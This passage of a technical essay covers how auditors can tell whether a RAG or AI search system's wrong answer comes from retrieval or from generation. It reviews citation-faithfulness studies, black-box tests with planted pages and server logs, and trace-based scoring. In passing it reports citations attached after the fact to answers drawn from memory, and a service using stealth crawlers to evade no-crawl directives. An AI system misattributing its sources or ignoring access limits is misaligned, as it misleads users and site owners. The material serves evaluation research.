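The best objection to the claim that outsiders cannot separate retrieval failures from generation failures is that they can compare an answer with the source it cites. This objection has some force. For example, Gemini gave a figure of "about 14%" and cited a video that contained the right figure, 19%. Generation therefore probably failed, unless Gemini had worked from an incomplete or garbled version of what the video said. An auditor could sort all the unsupported claims this way, and a developer would learn more from the sorted list than from a single error rate.

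But this reasoning assumes that the cited page is one that the system gave to the model and that the model used. Pages that a system retrieves, uses and cites can be three different sets:

| What the cited page contains | Likely conclusion | What may have happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Generation failed | The text given to the model left that part out, or the system found the page after writing the answer |
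| Nothing relevant | Retrieval failed | The model misread a better page and cited this one |
| The same wrong answer | Retrieval failed by supplying a bad page | The model had good pages but answered from memory, and the system then found a page that agreed |

*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages that search systems cited with the pages listed in their search logs. It used nearly 14,000 answers that 11 models gave in March and April 2025 to users of LMArena, a site for comparing AI models. Perplexity's Sonar models typically listed ten relevant pages and cited five. An auditor who read only the cited pages could not trace an error to one of the other five. About 30% of all the answers cited nothing, which left no source to check.

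The logs listed no pages for 24% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o models and 34% of those from Google's Gemini models, even though search was switched on. Either the model answered from what it learned in training or the log was incomplete. GPT-4o's logs matched its citations almost perfectly, which Strauss and colleagues attribute to OpenAI removing most uncited pages from the logs. But 7% of the links GPT-4o cited were missing from the logs. The model may have reproduced those addresses from its training data, or OpenAI may have removed some cited pages too.

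These models are old, but the pages a system cites can still differ from the pages it retrieves. OpenAI tells developers that the citations in an answer show only the most relevant references, and that the full list of pages the model consulted is often longer. Google returns a table that links passages in Gemini's answer to web pages, and the Gemini audit took its pairs of claims and videos from this kind of data. A link shows that Google's system associated a sentence with a video, but not that the sentence came from the video.

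In some systems, the cited page cannot have influenced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes designs in which the model writes an answer without citations and a separate search then looks for pages that support it. If such a system cites an irrelevant page, the citation search has failed, but an auditor can infer little from this about the search that came before the answer.

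### Citations attached after the fact

Systems that write the citations along with the answer can have the same problem. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the page supports the statement and also helped to produce it. When a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so, the output is the same whether the model took the fact from the page or already had the answer from training and then looked for a page that agreed. They call the second case post-rationalization.

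To test for it, they used Command R+, a model that its maker, Cohere, had trained to answer from documents and cite them:

1. The model answered a question from five passages and cited some of them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another passage.
3. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

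After the phrase was added to a passage that the model had considered relevant but had not cited, the model cited that passage 57% of the time, compared with 12% for a random document.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control to measure how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still among its passages.

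The control matters because the model cites some passages even without planted words. When the researchers chose passages that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer, it cited them 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, so the high rate is not evidence of widespread post-rationalization. For passages that the model had not cited, the control rate was zero, so the planted words caused every switch. The citation moved to these passages for 145 of 1,123 sentences (13%) on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages.

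These figures are much lower than 57%, but the studies differ in more than the model. Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the original phrase reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers. Neither study shows exactly how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. A passage ending in "Heath Ledger plays the" gives some support for the answer, so a citation that switches to it is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. A citation that does not switch may still have been added after the model had produced the answer. An auditor looking for the cause of errors would also need the rate among wrong answers, which may be higher.

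Training a model to search better does not seem to solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three research agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' rates on the Wikipedia questions ranged from 7.5% to 18.6%. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points from the original model, but it found no improvement of that size.

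Evidence from inside a model suggests how it can produce a citation separately from its answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to add a citation. Early in processing, the model appeared to check whether the name in the question also occurred in the document. Changing the values at that name in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the text there was the same in both runs. The values at the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected.

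Amplifying the components involved in citation also made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had missed, with a negligible effect on the accuracy of its answers. This shows that a model can produce a correct answer and a plausible citation by partly separate processes. However, the model was small and answered simple questions, and larger commercial models may work differently.

Both planting experiments used only inputs and outputs, but the researchers chose the passages that the model received. A black-box auditor of a commercial search product chooses only the question, so the experiments do not show that outsiders can test citations.

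### When both stages fail

Some wrong answers result from more than one fault. For example, the retrieved passages might not mention where Shannon was born, and the model might answer "Detroit" instead of "I don't know". Either a better search or a model less prone to guessing would probably have prevented the error.

Researchers use different rules to attribute such errors to retrieval or generation. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) counts a retrieval failure whenever necessary evidence is missing, even if the answer is right, and a model failure only if the evidence was sufficient. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) attributes the error to the generator if it received more than half of the passages known to contain the answer. It does the same if no such passages exist, because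 the model should probably have declined to answer. If a question needs three passages and the search finds only two, a wrong answer is a retrieval failure under the first rule and a generation failure under the second.

Even for an auditor with full access to the system, the result can depend on the rule used to attribute errors to retrieval or generation. In a hypothetical set of 100 wrong answers, 25 repeated a false statement from the retrieved passages, which did not contain the correct answer. In another 40, the passages lacked the answer and the model made one up. In the remaining 35, the passages contained the answer but the model got it wrong.

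| Rule | Blamed on retrieval | Blamed on generation |
|---|---|---|
| Blame retrieval whenever the passages were insufficient | 65 | 35 |
| Blame generation whenever the model misread or went beyond the passages | 25 | 75 |
| Blame every stage that failed | 65 | 75 |

The definitions of retrieval and generation failure used here correspond to the top row. Their advantage is that they assign every error to exactly one stage, but they don't count it as a generation failure when a model invents an answer because retrieval gave it nothing to base one on.

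A developer may care more about how many errors a repair would remove, which can differ from the number of errors in which retrieval failed. Suppose retrieval fails on 50 of 100 hard questions, and the model gets 30 of those wrong. It also gets 20 of the other 50 wrong. Retrieval then failed in 30 of the 50 errors, or 60%. But if perfect retrieval made the first 50 questions as easy as the rest, the model would still get 20 of them wrong, so the repair would remove only 10 of the 50 errors, or 20%.

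Sometimes an error requires both a loaded question and a bad page. Suppose a user asks, "Why does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?", and this wording leads the search engine to a page that repeats the myth. Suppose also that the model answers correctly when the myth appears only in the question or only on the page, but wrongly when it appears in both. Compared with a neutral question, the loaded wording has no direct effect, because the model would still answer the loaded question correctly using the neutral question's pages. It also has no indirect effect by Pearl's definition, because the model would answer the neutral question correctly even with the bad page. Yet the total effect is a wrong answer. Pearl showed that direct and indirect effects defined this way need not add up to the total when causes interact.

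The boundary between retrieval and generation is less clear when the language model runs the search. If the model writes a poor query or decides not to search at all, the passages will be insufficient and the error will count as a retrieval failure, although the search engine did not cause it. A mistake at one step can also affect the queries at later steps.

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, tested whether several diagnostic methods could find the original mistake in such a system. They changed a fact in the passages retrieved at a chosen step, let the agent continue, and gave the methods the full trace and the correct answer. In 51 failed runs the fault was at the second step. One method repaired a single step, kept the others as they were, and asked for a new answer. It picked the right step 59% of the time. Another method repaired a step, let the agent redo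 everything after it, and was right only 14% of the time.

The difference probably comes from what each repair changes. Both methods try the earliest step first. If the agent starts again after the first step, it searches again at the second and may never retrieve the altered fact. The answer is then correct, and the method attributes the error to the first step, even though nothing went wrong there.

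## Tests from outside that narrow down the failing stage

Auditors cannot tell from ordinary questions whether retrieval or generation failed, but they can often run other tests from outside the company. They can switch off the search, paste in a document, or ask for an answer that the sources lack. They can also read the data that some interfaces return, or publish a page and watch who fetches it. Each test can make some explanations of an error less likely if a particular assumption holds. The last two go beyond a strict black-box audit because the auditor observes more than the system's answers.

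### Asking with search switched off

The auditor asks the same question with search on and off, and compares the answers. Some apps have a switch for this, and a developer using an API can leave out the search tool. The setting is an input, so the test is still black-box.

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, did this with 783 questions about facts old enough for the models to have learned in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to search for 681 of them:

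| Search off | Search on | Questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 210 | Parametric knowledge, the pages or both supplied the answer |
| Wrong | Right | 295 | The pages supplied the answer |
| Right | Wrong | 33 | The pages were misleading, or the model misread good ones |
| Wrong | Wrong | 143 | The search missed the answer, or the model failed to use it |

The model made 176 errors after searching. For 143 of them the test gives no hint of which stage failed. In the other 33 cases searching seems to have done harm, but either stage could be responsible. (Kale's counts for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are harder to use. They imply that at most about half of the answers were right without search, while the paper reports 73% to 76%.)

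The test is better at showing when a correct answer doesn't prove that retrieval worked well. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 hard questions meant to require long web searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them without tools, counting a question as answered if any of four attempts was right.

An auditor can keep a model from answering from memory by asking about things that happened after its training. *LiveBrowseComp* includes 335 questions that depend on obscure facts that were less than 90 days old when the researchers wrote the questions. With search off, every model scored below 2%, so nearly all the right answers with search on must have come from retrieved pages. Such questions have to be replaced as new models come out.

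Another experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that a model whose search fails does not simply fall back on what it knows, so its answer with search off can differ from the one it would give after a failed search. The researchers gave six models a searchable collection of documents after removing every document that supported the right answer. The models' average score was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they could not search. The collection still contained pages chosen to be distracting, which probably explains part of the drop.

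Switching search on also does not guarantee that a model will search. Kale asked four models 288 questions whose answers had changed since their training. Each model skipped the search on 6% to 12.5% of the questions and got all of those wrong. GPT-5-mini skipped it on 36, which account for about 40% of its 91 errors. Errors made without a search still count as retrieval failures.

### Pasting in the right document

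When an AI system with search answers a question wrongly, an auditor can use a strictly black-box test to check whether retrieval was the problem. The auditor finds a document that contains the answer, pastes it into the prompt with the question, and turns search off. If the model now answers correctly, it can read the answer when it has it, which points towards retrieval as the original problem. If it still gets the answer wrong, better retrieval alone would probably not have helped.

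In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested on a large scale whether errors came from retrieval or generation, using models that are now old. They took 830 of the BrowseComp questions and had people check which documents supported each answer. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% correctly with a simple keyword search and 35.4% with a stronger search method. When the researchers put all the supporting documents in the prompt, it answered 93.5% correctly. Annotators confirmed that the documents were sufficient to answer the 54 or so questions it still got wrong, so those errors were generation failures.

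The jump from 14.6% to 93.5% doesn't isolate the errors caused by retrieval, because pasting in the documents changes several things at once. The search tool showed GPT-4.1 only the first 512 tokens of each result, roughly 400 words, whereas the pasted documents were complete. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer wasn't in the first 512 tokens of any document, so the search could find the right document and still not return the answer. Pasting also meant that the model no longer had to plan a series of searches or pick out the right document among irrelevant ones.

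That last difference matters most for diagnosis. In *LiveBrowseComp*, four models used a supporting document within three steps of retrieving it only 25% to 32% of the time. A model could therefore ignore a page that its search found, yet answer correctly when the auditor pastes in the same page. The auditor would then wrongly blame retrieval instead of generation. Adding several irrelevant pages to the pasted text would make the test more realistic, but the auditor cannot know which pages the real search returned.

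A wrong answer is more informative, as long as the document fits within the model's input limit. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% in the same experiment, but the documents for 50 questions exceeded its limit. Some errors come from faulty reasoning instead. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) gave models only the relevant 0.2% of a set of company records, and no model answered every question correctly.

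An auditor who doesn't know the right document can paste in results from another search engine. Kale gave the models a summary of Google's top two results, and GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the 288 recent questions rose from 68% to 88%. Kale warns that this compares two whole systems, not just two search engines. One difference is that the Google version always searched. When GPT-5-mini used its own search, it was right 78% of the time, so about half of the gain could have come from always searching.

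Pasting in the text and switching off search work best together. Using the knuckle-cracking myth as an example, Chen, Qian and colleagues ask a model what the supplied text implies and, separately, how it answers without the text. If the two answers differ, the final answer suggests which one the model followed, but if they match, the comparison can't show which it followed.

### Asking for answers that are not there

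An auditor can also ask a question whose answer is missing from the system's sources. A system meant to answer only from those sources should decline. If it answers anyway, the answer came from what the model learned in training or from a guess.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three products that answer questions from a customer's own documents. They collected one document for each of 1,000 factual questions and uploaded the same collection to OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer, and the researchers kept these as a test. They asked everything three times, which gave 54 trials per product:

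| Product | Answered | Of these, correct | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | 53 | 33 | 20 |
| OpenAI | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Google's product answered nearly every time, and most of its answers were correct. An audit that scored only accuracy would have counted the 33 correct answers as successes, although the collection could not have supplied them. The test assumes that none of the other 999 documents contains the answer either.

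Auditors can also use these results to estimate $a$, the error rate when retrieval fails, which they cannot estimate from ordinary questions. The rate of retrieval failure is at most $e/a$, where $e$ is the overall error rate.

For Google's product, $a$ is about 20/54, or 37%. The product gave 70 wrong answers in the 2,946 trials where the collection contained the answer, so $e$ is 2.4%. Retrieval therefore failed on at most about 6% of those questions. The estimate of $a$ rests on only 18 questions, so $a$ could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%, which puts the upper limit between 4% and 16%. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way whether the search misses an answer or the collection doesn't contain one.

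By the same calculation, CustomGPT.ai's retrieval could fail on up to 39% of questions, because a product that usually declines to answer gives few wrong answers when its search fails. Counting refusals might seem to be another way to estimate these failures, since a refusal suggests that the search found nothing.

The researchers found that refusals that look like retrieval failures from outside can have another cause. In pilot runs, they compared the text that CustomGPT.ai had retrieved with the correct answers. They report that in a third of its failures, the product refused to answer even though the retrieved text contained the answer. A later passage in the paper says that in the same third of cases the product "abstained or answered incorrectly", so refusals may make up less than a third.

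All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai. The pilot finding is unflattering to their product, so their employment gives little reason to doubt it. Their employment matters more for the paper's scoring, in which a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a right one earns and a refusal scores zero. CustomGPT.ai refused 11.1% of questions, OpenAI's product 3.3% and Google's 0.2%. Under that scoring, OpenAI's product still came first and CustomGPT.ai came last. The prompts also differed, because Do Rosario and colleagues told the OpenAI and Google products to decline when the documents lacked an answer but could not send CustomGPT.ai the same instruction.

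Asking questions whose answers are missing from the uploaded documents is still a black-box test if those documents count as inputs. Comparing the retrieved text with the right answers, as the researchers did in the pilot, requires internal access. The missing-answer test is harder to set up on the open web, because nobody can check that an answer appears nowhere. The nearest equivalent is to ask about something invented.

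### Reading what the interface returns

The parts of a trace that some interfaces return give any paying customer a little internal access.

The model's search query alone can sometimes point to the fault. Kale asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016. The model searched for "OKF CEO", without the year, and answered with Renata Avila instead of Pavel Richter. The missing year is fairly clearly the cause, because nothing in the query would have led a search engine to prefer pages from 2016.

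Kale and other annotators sorted a sample of failed searches by cause. They blamed the query when it left out something important, the sources when the query was good but the pages were not, and the model when a relevant page had the answer. They blamed the model least often for all four systems. The exact shares are unreliable, since those for GPT-5 on recent questions add up to 107%. The annotators also had to assume that a model that cited a page had received the relevant part of it.

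Other returned data are cruder. CustomGPT.ai returns citations, while Google's interface reports whether it attached any passages to the request. Do Rosario and colleagues looked at wrong answers to questions that the collection could answer. Of these, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's had citations and all of Google's had passages attached. This doesn't rule out a retrieval failure, because a passage may not contain the answer. Google's product also reported passages for nearly every question, whether or not it answered correctly, so their presence could not help explain the errors.

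CustomGPT.ai's refusals were more informative. It declined 289 times when the collection contained the answer, and 258 of those refusals came without citations, probably because its search found nothing. But a missing source list can also have other causes. Grossman and colleagues found 121 queries that Gemini responded to without returning any sources. Some needed none, such as a request for the letters of the alphabet, and others it could not answer, such as a request for lunch spots nearby.

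Data from an API also describe only that API. Google's AI Overviews and Gemini rely on mostly different pages, so the passages retrieved by one cannot explain an error in the other.

### Planting pages and reading the server log

An auditor who owns a website can use it to test an AI service's retrieval stage. The auditor publishes a page containing a code that nobody could guess, then asks the service about the page. If the code appears in the answer, the service must have read the page, because the model could not know the code from training. The website's access log, which records every request for a page, shows whether and when the service fetched it.

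The network company Cloudflare used a simple version of this test. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, it describes setting up new domains that no search engine had indexed, with instructions for crawlers to stay away. Perplexity still gave detailed information about their content when asked.

If the auditor does not give the page's address, the service also has to find the page. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published pages on 56 topics that had almost no other coverage, then asked three AI services about the topics. They recorded whether each answer used the page's content, linked to the page, or did both or neither. A link without the content shows that the service found the page, but not that the page influenced the answer. When neither appears, search engines may not have indexed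 the page, the service may have ranked it too low, or the model may have read it and left it out.

The most thorough study of this kind is *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers ran two websites of their own, changed the pages between questions, and recorded every request. They tested the search services that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sell to developers, ran a few tests on Google's, and tried ten consumer apps. Each page had codes at known depths and an address used in no other test, so the researchers could match every request to a question. They ran most tests at least three times.

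Combining the log with the answer gives four cases:

| Request in the log | Current code in the answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The service fetched the page and the model read it |
| Yes | No | The text was lost on the way, an older copy took its place, or the model did not use it |
| No | Yes | The service used a stored copy |
| No | No | The service did not try, or remembered an old version or an earlier failure |

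The services often downloaded a file without passing all of its text to the model. All three downloaded test files in eight formats, but OpenAI's did not use those in Markdown, XML, CSV or Word format. The cause was the label that a web server attaches to a file, since OpenAI's service read a file labelled as HTML but rejected the identical file labelled as Markdown. None of the services read text that a page adds with JavaScript, and xAI's read only the first half megabyte of a long page. A site owner who saw only the server log would think the page had reached the model.

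Services also differed in how they handled pages that failed to load. Anthropic's usually stopped after one attempt, while OpenAI's tried three to eight times after a server error. xAI's typically sent several requests at once whether or not there was an error. A brief outage could therefore leave a page out of one service's answer but not another's.

The third case was common too. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question using a copy of a page they had already fetched for another, which left no new entry in the log. After the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's service could return the new version as early as about half an hour later, while Anthropic's and xAI's returned the old version for a day or more. The services mostly ignored websites' instructions on how long others may keep a copy.

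They also stored failures. Up to about 11 hours after the researchers repaired a page that had returned an error, Anthropic's service still described it as broken, without checking it again.

The most misleading result came from OpenAI's service. In about 60% of the follow-up questions asked after a page had changed, it fetched the new version but answered from the old one. Chen, Canini and colleagues suggest that the service answers from its stored copy and uses the new fetch to update that copy for the next question. Consistent with this, the outdated answers used about a third less input text than the updated ones. If they are right, these are retrieval failures, because the model never received the current page, although the log makes it look as if retrieval worked.

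An auditor can avoid stored copies by adding a random tag to the end of the page's address, since all three services treated the tagged address as a new page. But if a stale copy caused the original error, adding the tag makes the error disappear.

The researchers call their study black-box because they had no access to the companies' systems. It does not meet the stricter definition used here, because the log records requests that the retrieval stage sends before any answer exists. But the study needs no cooperation from the companies.

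Their questions also specified the page to read, so the study tested fetching and reading but not whether a search would have found the page. Both websites were new, and services may treat established sites differently. Some behaviour also changed during the study; from mid-October, Anthropic's service fetched pages again if the website had marked them as not to be stored.

### Why most findings could not be checked on other sites

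An auditor cannot read the log of someone else's website, plant a code on it, cause an error there or decide when a page changes. Chen, Canini and colleagues could therefore check only two findings on public sites: the handling of file types and the use of old copies.

File types were easy to test, because the service either quoted a file or did not. OpenAI's service rejected 98% of public XML files and read 95% of plain-text ones.

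Old copies were much harder to detect. The researchers chose 90 home pages that change often and asked each service to quote a particular passage. They asked once with the normal address and once with a random tag added to the address to force a new fetch. If only the tagged version produced the current text, they counted the normal answer as stale. To see how often this would happen by chance, they also counted the cases where only the normal address produced the current text.

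For Anthropic, the researchers found 20 stale answers and 3 reversals, which is clear evidence of old copies. For OpenAI the counts were 10 and 9, so the test was inconclusive. Services misquoted passages or said they could not read the page so often that the researchers could not reliably tell a stale answer from a wrong one. Citations did not help, since xAI's service cited the page in nearly every answer, including the 46% in which it said it could not read the page.

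The researchers checked their method using Anthropic's interface, which reports when it fetched a page and what text it received. Only about three quarters of the answers they had labelled stale were stale, and they had missed half of the stale answers.

Public counters that only go up, such as the number of blocks in the Ethereum blockchain, gave better results. A wrong value from such a counter shows how old the copy is. Google's answers were typically current, OpenAI's about an hour old, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Few questions people ask have answers of this kind.

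### One wrong answer, five tests

Kale asked where the latest Summer Olympic Games were held. The model searched for "Summer Olympics host cities", cited Wikipedia's list of host cities and answered "Tokyo". The right answer was Paris. At least six things could have gone wrong:

- The model did not search.
- The search returned the wrong pages.
- The service cannot read pages like this list.
- The service used an old or shortened copy of the list.
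- The model received the right text but answered from parametric knowledge.
- The model cannot work out the answer from the list.

The first four failures occur in retrieval and the last two in generation. The search query and the citation are real, but the results of the other four tests below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

With search turned off, the model again says "Tokyo". The error could therefore come from knowledge stored in the model's weights, but all six explanations remain possible. If it had said "Paris", the fifth explanation would have become unlikely.

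With the current Wikipedia list pasted into the prompt, the model outputs "Paris". It can work out the answer from the list, so the last explanation is unlikely. It may still have missed the entry for Paris when the list appeared among other search results.

The auditor removes the answer by deleting Paris and all later hosts from the pasted list of Olympic hosts, then tells the model to answer only from the text. The model says "Tokyo" without pointing out that the list may be incomplete. The original error could therefore have come from a list that was cut short or one that predated the Paris Games. If the model had declined to answer, both explanations would have been less likely.

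The interface returned a search query, so the model did search. The model also cited a page whose current version contains the answer, so retrieving the wrong pages is unlikely to have caused the failure. Because it uses this returned data, the test is no longer strictly black-box.

In a planted-page test, the auditor publishes a similar list for an invented sporting event, with a code next to the latest host. The log contains a request for the page and the service's answer includes the code, so the service can evidently fetch and read such a list.

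| Explanation | Stage | Search off | Document pasted in | Answer removed | Returned data | Planted page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not search | Retrieval | Possible | Possible | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Wrong pages | Retrieval | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Cannot read such pages | Retrieval | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
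| Old or shortened copy | Retrieval | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Ignored the right text | Generation | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Cannot work out the answer | Generation | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Two explanations remain, one from each stage, and repeating the question will not reliably show which is right. If the model outputs "Paris" the next day, the service may have replaced an old copy of the list, or the model may have used the right entry this time.

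Kale classified this error as a failure to use the evidence, which would make it a generation failure. That is correct if the text that reached the model mentioned the 2024 Paris Games, but neither the search query nor the citation shows whether it did.

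## Finding the failing stage with retrieved passages and internal records

An auditor who can read the retrieved passages in the prompt for each question can usually tell whether retrieval or generation caused a wrong answer. This doesn't require access to the model's weights or the system's source code.

With the passages, an auditor can also calculate rates that can't be determined from the answers alone. Suppose the passages are insufficient for 40 of 400 questions, and the system answers 30 of those 40 wrongly, along with 18 of the other 360. Retrieval then fails on 10% of questions ($m$), and the error rate is 75% when it fails ($a$) and 5% when it succeeds ($b$). If the 40 questions are otherwise no harder than the rest, perfect retrieval would cut the overall error rate from 12% to about 5%.

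A company that runs its own system can store the passages in a trace. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) recommend recording which passages the search returned and how it ranked them, along with the versions of the model and its instructions. A complete trace is also a new store of personal data, so for most requests they would record which passages the model received but not their text, which the document collection already holds. This works if the collection keeps old versions. When passages come from the open web, a page may have changed by the time anyone investigates, so the trace has to include the text.

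### Context recall and faithfulness

Darapaneni and colleagues base the diagnosis on two scores. Context recall measures whether the passages contained what the answer needed, and faithfulness measures whether the passages support the answer that the model gave. As shares, they are

$$\text{context recall} = \frac{\text{needed facts that the passages contain}}{\text{facts needed for a correct answer}}$$

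$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{statements in the answer that the passages support}}{\text{statements in the answer}}$$

According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the evaluation toolkit RAGAS calculates faithfulness this way.

In the book's example, an AI assistant tells an insurance officer that a policy covers damage from a burst water heater. The policy has a clause that excludes such damage. Either the clause never reached the model, or it did and the model contradicted it. The book proposes this rule for deciding:

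| Context recall | Faithfulness | Verdict on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Retrieval failure |
| Adequate | Low | Generation failure |
| Adequate | Adequate | The reference answer or the judge may be wrong, so a person checks |

Low recall decides the matter whatever the model did with the passages, even if it invented an answer.

Darapaneni and colleagues tested the rule on 600 simulated wrong answers, each with a planted cause. It assigned 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation, and left 34 undetermined. Its result matched the planted cause for 91% of the answers, or about 546, so it chose the wrong stage for roughly 20 of the 566 answers it assigned.

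Real errors are likely to be harder to trace than simulated ones. Someone who simulates a fault gives each wrong answer a single known cause and decides how clearly it shows in the scores. In a real system, both stages may have failed, and the two scores have to be estimated by a judge model that makes its own mistakes.

The last row of the table also leaves out some generation failures. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* describes a case in which a user asked for the facts of a defendant's crimes, and the model instead correctly reported the verdict and the sentence. An answer like this can be completely faithful to good passages and still fail to answer the question. Someone who followed the rule would first look for a fault in the reference answer.

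### Judging the passages without the right answer

To calculate context recall, an auditor has to know the right answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that doesn't require it. A question has sufficient context if some plausible answer follows from the information in the passages. If the question is which country Ali lives in, the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

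Joren and colleagues labelled 115 sets of passages by hand and asked several models to do the same. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched the human labels 93% of the time. Checking only whether the known right answer appeared in the passages matched them 81% of the time. Because the sample is small, Gemini's true accuracy could be from about 88% to 98%.

Sufficient context differs from high context recall when the passages are false. If the only retrieved page says that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a plausible answer follows from it, so the context is sufficient. A wrong answer based on that page would then look like a generation failure. Context recall would be low, however, so the rule above would assign the error to retrieval. Joren and colleagues accept that false passages can count as sufficient because they want to judge the passages before anyone knows the right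 answer. They generally count the context as insufficient if the passages contradict each other.

The label also puts every set of passages into one of two classes. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* describes a later benchmark with five levels, including one for evidence that only partly supports an answer but still lets a reader infer it.

Joren and colleagues sorted the results by whether the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question. When they didn't, the best models of 2024 still answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess. In other cases the model could answer from its training alone, or by combining its training with partial information from the passages. An investigation that starts from wrong answers will miss all these retrieval failures.

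The models also declined fewer questions when given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Part of the drop is desirable, because the passages often contained the answer. But when the context was insufficient, the models still often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Joren and colleagues also looked at wrong answers given with sufficient context. Sometimes the source conflicted with the reference answer, and sometimes the model failed to combine facts that it had. In a substantial number of cases, they found it hard to determine the cause of the error even though they could see the passages.

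### Chunking, search and reranking

Retrieval often has several parts. A typical system splits documents into short chunks and searches for those that best match the question. Another model then reranks the results and passes only the top few to the generator. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors* lists 16 types of error across chunking, search, reranking and generation.

One user asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The answer was in a chunk that described "the country" as facing the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form, but the search missed it because the chunk did not name the Philippines. The researchers call this a chunking error because the split had separated the sentence from the name it depended on. Another question was which of two defendants received the longer sentence. The search found the passage about the man sentenced to eight years, but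 the reranker placed it too low for it to reach the model, which named the man sentenced to four.

In both cases an auditor who saw only the final passages would know that something was missing but not why. Finding the part at fault takes more records:

| Record | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Passages given to the model | Retrieval from generation |
| Search results before reranking | Search from reranking |
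| Stored chunks and original documents | Chunking from search |

The researchers built an automatic classifier that uses all these records and the correct answers. They had first labeled 377 real errors by hand with the earliest stage at fault, and the classifier chose the same stage for 57.8% of them.

Choosing among four stages is harder than choosing between two, so a fair comparison with the simulated errors has to merge chunking, search and reranking into retrieval:

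| | Classifier chose retrieval | Classifier chose generation |
|---|---|---|
| People chose retrieval (284) | 224 | 60 |
| People chose generation (93) | 31 | 62 |

Agreement rises to 286 of 377, or 76%, which is still well below 91%. People assigned 75% of these errors to retrieval, so labeling every error "retrieval" would have matched their judgments almost as often. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* cites a comparison of 21 AI judges that also found that raw agreement overstates how well judges do, because it includes agreement by chance.

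Some of the disagreement comes from the methods' different criteria for assigning an error to a stage. The classifier assigns an error to generation when more than a set share of the relevant passages reached the model. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool for comparing RAG systems, sets its threshold for the retrieved evidence at 70%, because systems can often answer correctly with part of it. If a question needs five passages and three arrive, the 60% retrieved falls short of *RAGExplorer*'s threshold, but a tool with a 50% threshold would assign the error to generation. People who look for the earliest mistake may disagree with both.

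The human reviewers also checked 406 answers that an AI judge had marked incorrect, and overruled the judge on 29 of them (7%). So the rule's third verdict, that the judge or the reference answer is at fault, is common enough to matter.

The classifier's totals were still useful for choosing repairs, because they pointed to chunks that broke off mid-context and to relevant chunks that never reached the generator. After the researchers split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the generator, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. Errors that the classifier assigned to chunking, search or reranking fell from 560 to 246, while generation errors rose from 272 to 288.

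Such a rise may be a side effect of retrieving more passages. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that better retrieval did not always lead to better answers, perhaps because extra passages make the right one harder to pick out. If a model overlooks the right passage among 20 others, that counts as a generation failure under the rule, though retrieving fewer passages might fix it.

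### Planted faults in a search of several steps

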